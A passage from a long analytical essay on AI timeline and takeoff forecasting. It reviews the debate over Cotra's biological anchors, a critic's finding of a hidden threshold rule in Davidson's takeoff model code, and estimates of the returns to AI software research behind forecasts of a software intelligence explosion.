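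Cotra's model does include progress in algorithms. Yudkowsky replied that this covers versions of today's approach that need less computing power, whereas people would probably reach human-level AI by an approach that uses computation differently. He argued that if algorithms halve the computing power required every two to three years, they became about 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021. Methods from 2006 should then be able to reproduce any achievement of 2021 with 50 times the computing power. He thought it plainly false that, for instance, a program using 2006 methods could play professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times the computing power of AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players.

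Cotra answered in the comments that her requirement has a more complicated definition. She imagines giving a team of good researchers, about as large as AlphaGo's, an enormous budget in a given year and two to five years to solve the task. The requirement is the computing power their best plan would use. The team can make discoveries along the way, so it isn't limited to the algorithms of the year it started. She thought such a team could have matched AlphaGo several years earlier with significantly more computing power, though she wasn't sure how much more. Yudkowsky's test does not apply to her definition, but nobody can run the experiment she describes, so the quantity at the center of the model remains a matter of judgment.

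### Why wide error bars don't help

Cotra gave a spread of dates over many decades and listed ways she could be wrong. Yudkowsky thought this didn't fix the estimate. He imagined a law by which the IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were exactly true, nobody could date the disaster without knowing today's figure, and carefully averaging five different guesses at that figure, each with a wide interval, wouldn't provide that knowledge.

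A wide interval also needs a central estimate, and he thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. Knowledge accumulates, so the least compute known to be enough to build a mind should fall over time. In 2006 he had thought the estimate based on evolution was far too high, even though he could not have named the method that would need less compute.

Finally, he argued that a wider distribution is not always more modest. A very wide distribution with a median 50,000 years away implies about a 99% chance that human-level AI will not arrive in the next thousand years, which is a bold claim. Doubt about one's own model is therefore no reason to move a forecast toward 2050 in particular.

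This is the most convincing part of the essay, though it doesn't support Yudkowsky's own expectation that AI would come sooner. The OpenPhil character in the dialogue asks how Yudkowsky can know that the report's calculation is too high if it is worthless as an upper limit. Yudkowsky conceded that there was "some justice" in this. He said that the method tells us little about the date, and that he separately believed the date would be earlier. He refused to give a median year because he worried that a stated probability would be worse than his intuition, which left readers little with which to check that belief.

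### Limits and premises

Karnofsky defended a smaller use of the model in the Cold Takes post *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, which grants most of the specific weaknesses that critics had raised. He argued that if one expensive route to transformative AI would work, a better idea can only make it arrive sooner, so unforeseen discoveries undermine a point estimate but not a latest plausible date. Cotra had also seen a single giant training run as a useful upper limit, but she used it as a central estimate because she saw reasons it might be too low, and Yudkowsky attacked it in that role.

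An anchor gives an upper limit on the computing needed for general intelligence only if its route to general intelligence works. Yudkowsky mostly suspected that the design behind GPT-3, enlarged to the size of a brain, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level. Even the evolution anchor, the most generous of the six, has this problem. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubts that it is a true upper limit, citing Cotra's own hedges. Rerunning evolution requires simulating animals' environments as well as their brains, and Cotra found it "less clear" that the brains would account for most of the computing. No one knows how to specify a set of programs that contains a general intelligence and can be searched efficiently, either.

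Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) describes a different objection from the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, who saw the whole model as a wrapper around the assumption that Moore's Law will continue. If computing gets cheaper indefinitely, someone can eventually afford any amount of it, even enough to rerun evolution. The high probability of transformative AI this century then comes from that premise, and the anchors only affect how soon the AI arrives. The apparent estimate is in effect an argument from that premise, which its author needs to defend.

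Alexander never fully understood this objection. He wrote that every forecast has background assumptions, such as that no meteor hits the Earth, and that the model is useful because it produces a date given those assumptions. He is right that it does, but a meteor strike is unlikely, whereas many engineers doubted that chips would keep improving, and anyone who quotes the probability for the whole century is assuming that they will. Nostalgebraist also distrusted Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress, and that turned out to be the more important point.

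### Many small gains or a few large ones

In his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds" and in a 2021 exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano argued that discoveries mostly arrive as many small gains, which a smooth curve captures well. On this view, world output would double over a four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Yudkowsky accepted that small gains happen but expected some discoveries to be large and to change which curve matters. A modeler can represent discoveries with a growth rate if Christiano is right, but if Yudkowsky is right, that rate measures only the discoveries that resemble earlier ones.

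Carl Shulman defended the smooth view in a comment on Yudkowsky's essay. He thought computing power explained more of AI's progress than human research effort did, because computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude and research effort by only a few. More computing power also lets researchers run more experiments and makes some algorithms worth using for the first time. Vanessa Kosoy, another AI researcher, questioned whether old methods could catch up given enough hardware, for example whether the search technique of early chess programs could match AlphaGo, or a scripted chatbot of the 1960s could match GPT-3.

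Mark Xu replied that each algorithm has a range within which extra computing power improves its performance, and beyond which the gains shrink quickly. Within the old range, old and new algorithms perform similarly. A new algorithm mainly extends the range, so progress looks smooth as long as someone finds the next algorithm soon after the hardware for it exists. Kosoy noted that this also assumes the same steady relation between computing power and performance holds across very different algorithms, which she found suspicious. Christiano and Yudkowsky's disagreement is largely about this assumption.

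Christiano drew evidence from chess by comparing Fritz, which won the world computer championship in 1995, with Stockfish 8, a much later program. With the later software, a team could have won in 1995 while spending about one-fiftieth as much on computing as the winner did. Later hardware would have cut the cost by a factor of far more than 1,000. A fifty-fold saving over about twenty years is an improvement of only 22% a year. But he added that software matters much more if the goal is to play as well as a 2015 program, because the old program can't reach that level on any reasonable hardware.

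Christiano concluded that even a project with twenty years' worth of secret chess ideas would have had a limited advantage. But the comparison can't rule out jumps, because he chose a version of Stockfish from before its developers added neural networks, to leave out computing used during development. Those networks produced the 2020 jump that Erdil and colleagues plotted.

### The record to 2026

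Cotra warned in 2020 that her estimates were "very much in flux" and asked people not to spread them widely. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she recalled that the model's median of about 2050 had been close to her overall view in 2020, and she moved her own median to about 2040.

The largest error was in the rate of algorithmic progress. Cotra said she had "done very little research" into it. She relied mainly on a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who measured how much computation a network needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. By 2019 the figure had fallen 44-fold, halving every 16 months, which means efficiency rose about 68% a year. Cotra assumed a slower rate of about 30% a year for transformative AI, because researchers could not work on that goal directly.

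In 2025 John Crox compared such assumptions with Epoch AI's data and found that algorithms had been improving by about 200% a year. Growth in physical computing power also exceeded the forecast, though by less. Together they multiplied effective compute by 10.7 a year, compared with the 3.6 Cotra had expected. According to Astral Codex Ten, later research showed that the measured rate of algorithmic progress varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task. Matching a 2012 image classifier is easy, and researchers have already found most of the improvements for it. In Christiano's 2021 chess comparison, software progress likewise looked slow against a 1995 target and fast against a 2015 one.

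This one parameter has a large effect. In the simplified calculation above, replacing the 2.5-year halving time with a tripling of efficiency every year moves the date for 10^33 operations from 2040 to 2030. When Crox put Epoch's figures into Davidson's model, the model also gave 2030. Alexander noted that 2030 is close to what many people in the field now expect. These forecasts agree, but no one can yet check them against the event.

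Few people caught the error by changing the inputs, although Cotra had published a spreadsheet for doing so. When Alexander tried it in 2022, he assumed faster progress in algorithms, but he also assumed slower progress in chips and lowered the share of national income that anyone would spend. These changes largely offset each other, and the median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. The researcher Marius Hobbhahn did guess in 2022 that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra had assumed. He also complained that entering this rate as a single number, without a range of uncertainty, made her model overconfident. The model's probability for dates as early as people now expect was under 10%.

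The evidence on sudden change is more favorable to Cotra. Alexander judged that by 2026 no new paradigm had replaced deep learning and that the scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the resources used to train it, had mostly held. Yudkowsky's suspicion that the GPT design would soon stop improving looks mistaken, since its descendants now do tasks that take people hours. This test is imperfect because developers changed the training methods as well as the scale. Alexander still gave Yudkowsky credit for expecting AI before 2050. Yudkowsky had reasoned that deep learning would either succeed quickly or, if it was going to take until the 2050s, be replaced by a better method first.

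The trend clearly changed once, around 2024, when developers found that models do better if they spend more computing power on an answer, and the length of the tasks AI could complete began to grow faster. Alexander considered this too small to count as the kind of discovery Yudkowsky had in mind, but he noted that it affected something Cotra wasn't measuring, because her model counts the computing used in training. That seems to be a modest point for Yudkowsky, who had predicted that later AI would use computation in ways the model didn't represent.

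The 200% figure doesn't settle the argument with Christiano either, because efficiency would rise 243-fold over five years whether it tripled every year or stayed flat for four years and then jumped. Telling these two paths apart would require data on how much each discovery contributed. Even a perfectly smooth record would be weak evidence about the next discovery, since Yudkowsky thought people could expect at most about two years' warning.

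## Hidden assumptions in Davidson's 2023 takeoff model

Cotra's forecast depended on one training requirement, the effective compute enough to train transformative AI. Davidson's takeoff model needs a series of such requirements because it has to work out what AI can do at each stage along the way. Davidson chose two of them, and a few lines of code calculate the others. A critic who read those lines found an assumption that most users would never notice and that can shift the timing of the model's investment boom by years.

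The critic then asked what anyone can learn about the world from the output of a formal model. The dispute was friendly. Davidson commented on a draft, and the critic credited him with improving it substantially.

### The disputed inputs

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do practically every cognitive task. The effective FLOP gap is the number of FLOP (arithmetic operations) needed to train AGI divided by the number needed to train AI that can do 20% of those tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020. He guesses that the gap is 10,000, so if training AGI takes 10^36 FLOP, training AI that can do 20% of tasks takes 10^32.

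The evidence for Davidson's guess about the size of the gap is thin, as he acknowledges. GPT-3 used about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2. After trying both, Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which would make it a factor of about 100,000. Brain size in people is weakly related to IQ, and extrapolating that relationship suggests a factor of only about 100. He considers anything from a factor of 10 to a factor of 100 million plausible.

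A third input determines when the world notices AI's economic potential. Davidson assumes that spending on AI research grows at its current pace until "wake-up", the point when AI could readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks, worth about $3 trillion a year. After that, the share of the world's AI chips used for the largest training run triples every year until it reaches a cap. Investment in hardware research grows by 17% a year, up from 4%, and investment in software research also grows faster. An earlier wake-up therefore brings forward much of what follows.

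Davidson's best-guess inputs give a takeoff of about five years. The better-known median of his Monte Carlo simulation, about three years, is lower because the simulation samples smaller gaps on average and allows that AI research may be easier to automate than other work.

### One rule for every threshold

The model also needs to know how much effective compute AI requires for 5% of tasks, or 50%. The code defines a quantity called unit, the seventh root of the gap. If top is the requirement for AGI, the requirement for any smaller share of tasks is

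top / unit^k

where k is a fixed number for each share. Between the listed shares, the code draws straight lines on a logarithmic scale. The next table gives the thresholds for Davidson's best guess and for a second case, in which top is 1,000 times higher and the gap is 1,000 times wider.

| Share of tasks | k | top = 10^36, gap = 10^4 | top = 10^39, gap = 10^7 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 10^36 | 10^39 | 1,000 times higher |
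| 50% | 4 | 5.2 × 10^33 | 10^35 | 19 times higher |
| 20% | 7 | 10^32 | 10^32 | none |
| 10% | 8.5 | 1.4 × 10^31 | 3.2 × 10^30 | 4.4 times lower |
| 5% | 9.5 | 3.7 × 10^30 | 3.2 × 10^29 | 12 times lower |
| 0% | 10.5 | 10^30 | 3.2 × 10^28 | 32 times lower |

An ordinary change of mind could lead someone to the second case. Suppose they think that larger versions of current language models will do 20% of tasks, but decide that the hardest tasks require reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns by trial and error. Davidson observed that this can take far more compute. GPT-1, an early language model, and AlphaStar, a program that plays StarCraft II, had similar numbers of parameters, but training AlphaStar took about 10,000 times as many operations. This person now believes that AGI needs 1,000 times more compute than they thought, but their view of easy tasks hasn't changed. To enter this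 belief in the model, they have to raise top and the gap together, so that the 20% threshold stays where it was. The model then puts wake-up about 2.5 years earlier.

This happens because the code uses the gap twice. The gap is defined as the distance from the 20% threshold to the 100% threshold, but the code also uses it to space out the thresholds below 20%. The 5% threshold, for example, equals the 20% threshold divided by gap^(2.5/7), so widening the gap 1,000-fold divides the 5% threshold by a further 1,000^(2.5/7), or about 12. The 6% threshold that triggers wake-up similarly falls nearly tenfold. This builds in the assumption that anything that makes the last tasks harder relative to the 20% threshold also makes the first tasks easier.

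Wake-up can come sooner even when the 20% threshold rises. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who advised on Davidson's report, preferred a requirement of 3 × 10^29 and a gap of 100. Raising these to 10^33 and 100,000 makes both 20% and 100% automation harder, yet wake-up again comes sooner. Davidson's *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* explains that he interpolates between the 20% and 100% thresholds, but it doesn't mention the extension below 20%, which determines the date of wake-up.

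The critic rewrote the code so that the lower thresholds are fixed fractions of the 20% threshold: about 14% of it for a tenth of tasks, 3.7% for a twentieth, and 1% for the point where automation begins. The 50% threshold becomes a weighted average of the 20% and 100% thresholds. These rules reproduce Davidson's numbers at his best guess, so the two versions differ only when a user changes top or the gap. The critic compared the versions in two scenarios. The first is the change of mind about reinforcement learning. In the second, AI reaches 20% automation at 10^32 operations, and then a clever trick with existing models produces AGI with almost no extra compute, so the gap is about 1.

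| Scenario | Result | Davidson's thresholds | Rewritten thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder final tasks | Wake-up | About 2.5 years earlier | Unchanged |
| | Length of takeoff | 8.6 years | 11 years |
| Cheap final step | Wake-up | 3 years later | Unchanged |
| | Arrival of AGI | A little over 1 year earlier | 3.4 years earlier |
| | Length of takeoff | Just over 9 months | 0.1 years longer |

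In the second scenario, Davidson's rule raises every threshold to 10^32. Investors then see no useful AI until almost everything becomes possible at once, which delays investment and therefore AGI.

In the first scenario, the rewritten rule raises the 50% threshold about 1,000-fold, to 5 × 10^36, while Davidson's rule gives 10^35. Part of the difference between 8.6 and 11 years probably comes from this higher threshold rather than from wake-up. The critic offered the new rule only to make the old one visible and did not claim that it was better.

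Davidson also had a reasonable argument for linking the two sides of the 20% mark. He suggested that if tasks lie close together above 20%, they probably lie closer together below it too. For example, if firms find it awkward to automate part of a job, that would compress both ranges. But the size of the link is hard to defend. The code makes the range below 20% half as wide as the range above it, counted in factors of ten, while Davidson wrote in his full report that he expected the range from 1% to 20% to be at least about as wide as the range from 20% to 100%. In the second scenario, changing the rewritten thresholds to match that expectation brought AGI a little over two years closer.

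The rule probably also affects the three-year headline estimate. Davidson discarded any random draw that implied AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy, which lowered the median gap from 10,000 to about 2,000. For a draw with a requirement of 10^33 and a gap of 10^6, his rule puts the 1% threshold at about 1.5 × 10^24 operations. The largest training run had already reached about 3 × 10^24, so the simulation rejects the draw. Under the critic's rule, automation begins only at 10^25, so the draw passes that test. Davidson's rule therefore removes some wide gaps, which make takeoff slower. The simulation would have to be rerun to find how much longer the median takeoff would be under the critic's rule.

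### Does a slower takeoff bring AGI sooner?

Davidson drew several general lessons from his model and thought they would hold even for people who rejected its focus on compute. One was that if the difficulty of AGI is fixed, a slower takeoff means AGI arrives earlier. He reasoned that AI able to speed up research would then have longer to help, an argument that doesn't need a simulation.

In the model, this follows if the user widens only the gap. The threshold rule strengthens the effect, because widening the gap 1,000-fold with the top fixed lowers the 20% threshold 1,000-fold but the 5% threshold almost 12,000-fold.

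The critic accepted the deduction but disputed what it implies about the world. Someone who learns that takeoff will be slow has usually learned why, and if the cause also delays AGI in another way, slower takeoff may not mean earlier AGI. To demonstrate this, the critic kept the requirement for AGI at 10^36 but raised the gap from 10^4 to 10^7, lowered the substitution parameter for research from −0.5 to −1.25, and switched off the trade-off between training an AI for longer and letting it think for longer. With these values, takeoff is slower and AGI arrives later than in Davidson's best guess.

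The substitution parameter, written ρ, sets how far plentiful AI labor on some tasks can make up for scarce human labor on others. Suppose AI automates a share x of research tasks, and people move to the rest. Each remaining task then gets 1/(1−x) times as much human labor as before. If the AI workforce is unlimited, the automated tasks stop holding anything back, and total research output rises by a factor of

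1 / (1−x)^(1 + 1/(−ρ))

At ρ = −0.5 the exponent is 3, and at ρ = −1.25 it is 1.8. The maximum gains differ widely:

| Share of tasks automated | Maximum gain at ρ = −0.5 | Maximum gain at ρ = −1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.95 times | 1.5 times |
| 50% | 8 times | 3.5 times |
| 75% | 64 times | 12 times |

Under the second value, AI that can do half of all research tasks speeds research up by less than half as much, so its early arrival matters less. The critic gave one explanation for all three changes. If takeoff is slow because companies find it hard to fit AI into tasks beyond the first 20%, then AI probably also substitutes poorly for people in research, which would justify the lower ρ. Fitting AI in would also be expensive, so companies might want only AIs that are cheap to run, and long thinking would be little use.

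The last step seems the weakest. Davidson reported that including the trade-off brings AGI about five years closer in his best-guess scenario, so removing it probably accounts for much of the result in the critic's example. But AI companies could still pay for long thinking in their own research, whatever other firms decide, and Davidson expects them to spend heavily on it.

The example shows that the lesson isn't a general law. Davidson did allow for some connections between inputs. In the Monte Carlo simulation, for instance, a high requirement for AGI tends to come with a wide gap. But the connections he listed as most important don't include one between the gap and the strength of research bottlenecks, which the critic's story needs. A cautious version of the lesson still holds, namely that earlier help from AI brings AGI closer unless whatever slowed takeoff also made that help less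 useful. The critic went further and denied that the model alone could support the lesson even "with non-trivial probability". That is a fair criticism of the simulation, but it overlooks how much of the case Davidson had made in words.

### Can takeoff last more than ten years?

Davidson's second disputed lesson was that takeoff won't last more than ten years unless AGI is very hard to develop. He expected effective compute in the largest training run to grow more than fivefold each year between 20% and 100% automation. Ten years of fivefold growth multiplies effective compute by about 10^7, so a longer takeoff would mean that AGI requires at least 10^7 times as much as 20% automation. He also thought 20% automation would take more than 10^27 operations, so a takeoff of more than ten years implies a requirement for AGI above 10^34. In the simulation, he found it hard to get such a takeoff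 with a requirement below 10^38.

The threshold rule alone doesn't refute this. Even with the critic's thresholds, the scenario that produced an 11-year takeoff had a requirement of 10^39.

The critic instead described a world that the simulation cannot produce. In it, AI automates a set of easy tasks, but the later ones need high-quality data that nobody has. Progress stalls, investors lose interest and takeoff takes decades, although AGI never needed an especially large amount of computing. Davidson's model has no variable for data, and its investment rules do not allow a collapse. The difficulty of producing a long takeoff in the playground is therefore evidence against this world only for someone who already believes that most worlds with a long takeoff and modest training needs work roughly the way the model does.

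The critic also suspected that Davidson's argument was circular. If his claims about the speed of progress came from the model, they couldn't support it, and if they came from elsewhere, he needed to say where. This seems too harsh, because Davidson cited outside measurements of progress in hardware and algorithms. But the estimate of fivefold growth partly relies on AI speeding up its own development, and that part comes from assumptions like those in the model.

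Much of the disagreement depends on what "hard" means. A shortage of data would make AGI hard to develop in the ordinary sense, so Davidson's lesson could still hold in the critic's example, but it would then mean little more than that slow progress implies something was difficult. The informative version measures difficulty in computing operations, so it depends on compute being the main obstacle. Davidson had acknowledged this weakness, writing that takeoff could be slower if data took a long time to collect, and that a fuller framework might measure a gap in both compute and data.

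Trent Kannegieter's *Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds (2023)* gives five independent arguments for expecting AGI later than Davidson did, one of which also concerns the quality of data. Davidson replied that the review made many good points, then explained his disagreements. Kannegieter accepted that breakthroughs in synthetic data, which computers generate to train other AIs, would largely remove his worry. But he wanted to see that such data could match reality both in each example and in how often different kinds of example occur. Evidence on that question would bear directly on the ten-year claim, and nobody can get it by varying the model's inputs.

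### Bridging premises

The critic argued that Davidson's model lacked "bridging premises", which are claims, backed by arguments, about what each variable stands for and why the real quantities interact the way the equations do. For example, someone who analyzes a conflict as a Prisoner's Dilemma first checks that there are at least two parties, that they want different things and that they are roughly rational. If those conditions fail, the mathematics is still correct but doesn't apply to the conflict. The critic wanted Davidson to say in a similar way which possible futures his equations describe and which they rule out.

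Davidson described many limitations of the model, usually with the direction in which each would push the result. The critic compared this to predicting how many meals a person will eat next week by multiplying the number of their children by a random number up to 10,000, then conceding that the estimate will be too low if people are hungrier next week or too high if they are poorer. It makes no sense to discuss the direction of an error without some reason to think the method tracks meals at all, however careful the caveats sound.

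The comparison is a caricature, as the critic admitted. Davidson's equations come from economic models of research and automation, and he fitted several of them to historical data. He also openly stated his largest premise, that some amount of compute would have been enough to train AGI with 2020 methods. The objection is more convincing for the smaller assumptions, such as the spacing of the thresholds, which he did not defend at length or include in his general lessons.

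Unstated premises matter more when people cite a result without its report. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson predicted that it would take about three years to go from AI that can do 20% of all human jobs to AI that can do all of them. That summary replaces cognitive tasks with jobs and omits the condition that firms could readily automate the tasks. The critic feared that headline numbers from long Open Philanthropy reports were anchoring people's estimates, and that people would then express their disagreements in the reports' terms. Someone who expects a data shortage, for instance, would feel pressed to restate that view as a wider FLOP gap.

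### Tasks that don't exist yet

Davidson himself pointed out that 100% automation in his model refers to the tasks people did around 2020, while the explosive growth at the end of his simulation requires that AI leave people nothing useful to do. Earlier waves of automation created new kinds of work. If that happens again, AI could master every task from 2020 while people still do newer ones that it can't.

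Davidson suggested that users who expect many new tasks could lower ρ, so that automated tasks matter less, and raise the requirement for AGI to cover the new tasks as well. The critic objected that the requirement then depends on how long takeoff lasts, which the model is supposed to estimate.

A simplified calculation shows the circularity. Suppose effective compute grows by half an order of magnitude each year, roughly Davidson's average when only human investment drives progress. A gap of four orders of magnitude then takes eight years to close. If new tasks also raise the requirement for AGI by a tenth of an order of magnitude (about 26%) each year, the gap after t years is 4 + 0.1t and AI has covered 0.5t. These are equal after ten years, when the requirement has risen from 10^36 to 10^37. To enter 10^37 at the start, a user would already have to know that takeoff will last ten years.

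In this example, one extra equation solves the problem, though someone would have to estimate how fast new tasks appear and how hard they are for AI. The problem is also smaller if progress is fast. If effective compute grew 100-fold each year, the same stream of new tasks would lengthen takeoff only from 2 years to 2.1. The objection therefore matters most to people who expect a slow takeoff.

The critic called this a "super-charged" version of the Lucas critique. In Lucas's version only people's behavior changes, but here a user also changes what the inputs mean, and has to hope that equations written for the old meanings still apply. In the critic's view, the model's detail makes this harder to check. With one equation and two inputs, a reader can ask whether a new interpretation still describes a coherent world. In Davidson's model, the requirement for AGI affects wake-up, spending, research,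 growth and the number of AIs that companies can run, so a user who redefines it has to trace the consequences through all of them. The critic concluded that people who expect many new tasks should not use the model at all.

The report's length also made it difficult to check. It runs to more than 200 pages, and one of its reviewers read the summaries, the mathematical description and a few other parts in depth but skimmed the rest. The detail still has advantages, because a simpler model without wake-up would have avoided the problem with the 5% threshold only by assuming that investors never react to what AI can do.

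### Replies and the open code

Davidson's best answer to the charge of overconfidence is that he adjusted the simulated results before making a forecast. He added about ten percentage points to the chance of a takeoff of less than a year, and otherwise lengthened takeoff by about 30%. He put the chance of a large jump near human level at about 6%. These adjustments address the delays and surprises he knew he had left out, but they can't account for a rule in the code that went unnoticed.

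In later answers to objections, Davidson called the treatment of investment a "significant weakness" of the report, because he never modeled companies' incentives to spend on AI research or large training runs. Spending instead follows rules that change at wake-up. Ryan Greenblatt, who reviewed the later economic model GATE, thought it handled investment better because it models how money from automation is invested in new chip factories. Davidson worried less about another omission, the time workers need to move to new tasks after AI takes over their old ones. He thought this delay would matter if AI replaced whole jobs, such as truck driving, but he expected AI to take over parts of jobs in AI research, which drives most of the acceleration in his model.

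Davidson and Epoch AI also ran the model 10,000 times in a Monte Carlo simulation, which tests whether the result depends on one particular set of inputs. When they repeated the simulation with a median requirement for AGI of about 10^31, five orders of magnitude lower, the median takeoff fell from 2.9 years to 1.7 and the median date for full automation moved from 2043 to 2033. A separate analysis found that the requirement for AGI was the most influential input, followed by the gap. These exercises test the inputs thoroughly, but every run applies the same rule for the thresholds, so they can't show how that rule affects the results.

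Anyone can run the model, however. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a public website, the playground, where visitors enter their own values and see the resulting graphs. A companion page, *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, sets out the equations. Epoch also published the code and invited comments on it. The critic found the threshold rule in the code after a member of the Epoch team pointed out where to look, and the spreadsheet that came with the report contained the same calculation. The model's openness therefore helped the critic find the assumption, as its defenders say openness should, whereas a verbal forecast with the same assumption would have given the critic no calculation to inspect.

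Kokotajlo, who called the model the best of its kind in the world, recommended that people spend ten minutes with the playground, changing each of the five or ten most important variables to the value they believe and watching what happens. He also suggested trying to make the model reproduce the future they already expected, to see how difficult that was. He did this himself with a requirement of 3 × 10^29, a gap of 100 and a doubled return to software research. In the resulting simulation, AI research was 4% automated by 2024 and 32% by 2026, and growth became explosive in mid-2028, about when he had predicted.

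This helps users learn how the model behaves and which inputs matter to their own views. But it is a poor way to find hidden structure, because the threshold problem appears when a user changes top and the gap together and then looks at wake-up, which few people would think to check. A match with a user's earlier expectations does not confirm the model or the expectations, because the user chose the inputs. Kokotajlo's match does show that the equations did not rule out his view, which is useful to know because many people found that view extreme.

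Checking the model against events is even harder. In the full *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson wrote that the quantities he uses to measure takeoff are mostly "not straightforwardly measurable, at least not today". Nobody publishes the share of cognitive tasks that AI could readily automate, so nobody can observe when it passes 6%. A later post, *Takeoff speeds update*, nevertheless describes the model as valuable because it simulates takeoff in detail from empirical data and informed estimates. Some of those inputs, such as the returns to software research that Kokotajlo doubled, come from historical records that other researchers can examine.

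## Estimating the returns to AI research

Once AI does the research that improves AI, whether progress speeds up depends largely on two numbers. One is r, the returns to software research, and the other measures how far extra research labor can make up for a fixed supply of chips. Several teams have tried to estimate them, so they are a good test of the criticism that takeoff models depend on parameters nobody can measure.

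### Dividing one growth rate by another

Davidson estimated r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency grows by 40% a year while effort grows by 20%, r is 2. Erdil and colleagues call this the naive method. It works well if both quantities have grown steadily for a long time, or if λ, the immediate return to extra effort, is large. Otherwise it can be far off, as they found for computer chess.

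They took 255 measurements of the playing strength of Stockfish and converted them into efficiency, meaning how much less computing a newer version needs to play as well as an older one. They measured research effort by the number of tests a day on Fishtest, the platform where developers try out changes to the engine. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, so the naive method gives r = 2.4. When they fitted the full growth equation, with random jumps added, they got r = 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15. In the toy model, growth is explosive if r is 2.4, but progress fizzles if r is 0.825.

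The answers differ because the fitted equation implies that Stockfish's recent pace can't last. With r at 0.825 and testing growing by 23% a year, efficiency growth would eventually settle at about 19% a year, roughly a third of its actual rate. The fitted value is also only slightly more than one standard error below the threshold of 1. Chess is the best-measured software field in the survey, and even its data aren't enough to determine whether r is above or below that threshold.

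The measure of effort is also awkward because a Fishtest test uses computer time as well as a programmer's idea. So 0.825 is partly a return on computing power, whereas the toy model requires the return on labor.

Erdil and colleagues also tested whether effort explains progress. If testing had no influence on Stockfish, a link as strong as the one they found would appear by chance about 0.4% of the time. For the productivity of the whole American economy, with a standard count of researchers as the input, the figure is 13%, which is too high to rule out that the count is irrelevant. Researchers and productivity both rose so steadily after 1948 that, for telling λ apart from β, 67 years of data contain only about as much information as three independent observations. The ratio r can still be estimated, at about 0.25, provided that effort matters. But the length of a takeoff depends on λ and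 β separately, as the two sets of values with r = 1.25 showed.

### Estimates by field

Most software fields have much less data than chess. For four of them, Erdil and colleagues had a single figure for progress, an average doubling time over a period of 4 to 21 years. They measured effort by counting the people who published papers in each field. Before looking at the data, they assumed a 90% probability that r was between 0.03 and 37, and then used that one figure to narrow the range.

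| Field | Efficiency doubled every | Naive r | Median r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Logic solvers | 2 years | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

All four medians are above 1, but only the range for logic solvers (programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once) excludes 1. The doubling time for logic solvers also has the weakest evidence. Erdil and colleagues combined the usual two-year doubling for hardware with a claim in one paper's abstract that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware.

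The ranges also depend on using the number of authors to measure research effort. The naive figure of 4.17 implies that the number of authors writing about logic solvers grew by about 8% a year. If the relevant effort also included the computers on which researchers tested their solvers, and grew by 35% a year, the same record would give r = 1. Erdil and colleagues warn that their results are sensitive to the choice of measure and that they have too little data to make it in a principled way.

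In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill compared estimates of the returns to research in vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Of the three, language models matter most for takeoff. Much of the probability was above 1, but the ranges also extended below it, and Ho and Whitfill called the available measures of inputs and outputs very imperfect.

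Cunningham and colleagues applied the naive method to today's AI companies. They assumed that the efficiency of AI software triples each year and that research effort, a mix of staff and computing power, does the same. This gives r = 1, exactly on the threshold. But they also list other published estimates of software progress, and if effort triples each year, these imply very different values:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | What the estimate covers | Implied r |
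|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Pretraining of small models | 0.37 |
| 2.5 times | Pretraining of the largest models | 0.83 |
| 3 times | Pretraining | 1 |
| 3.5 times | The whole training process | 1.14 |
| 10 times | The whole training process | 2.1 |

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. The rows measure partly different things, so an average of them would be misleading. The denominator is also uncertain, because staff numbers at the leading companies, which grew two- to threefold a year, include people who do no research.

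Critics who call r unmeasurable are therefore only partly right. Most estimates for AI lie within a factor of about three of 1, a much narrower range than complete ignorance would allow. But they do not settle the most important question about r, which is whether it exceeds 1, and nobody has yet observed r while AI does all the research.

### Forethought's forecast

The research organization Forethought built its 2025 work on such estimates. Eth and Davidson's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (2025) argued from the evidence on r that AI systems able to fully automate AI research could keep improving themselves faster and faster, even without additional chips. This process is called a software intelligence explosion.

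*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, estimates how far such an explosion would go, which Eth and Davidson had not done. Its model is only a few lines long and needs four inputs: how much software progress speeds up when companies first deploy the automated researchers, the value of r, how far software can improve before it reaches its limits, and how much AI workers get in one another's way.

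The evidence behind these inputs is uneven. The value of r relies heavily on the 2024 estimates by Epoch AI's researchers. The distance to the limits is mostly judgment. For some parts of it, such as how undertrained the human brain is compared with an ideal learner, a reader can see roughly where the number comes from. For others, Davidson asked people with relevant expertise to guess.

Davidson and Houlden estimated about a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into less than one. A year of progress here means a year at recent rates, which include growth in computing power.

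The toy model shows why the two probabilities differ so much. Davidson equated ten years of progress with an improvement in efficiency of about ten orders of magnitude, so three years is roughly a thousandfold gain, or ten doublings. Suppose that software efficiency triples each year before automation. The next table shows how many times faster software has to improve at the moment of automation for the whole gain to fit into one year, with β = 1:

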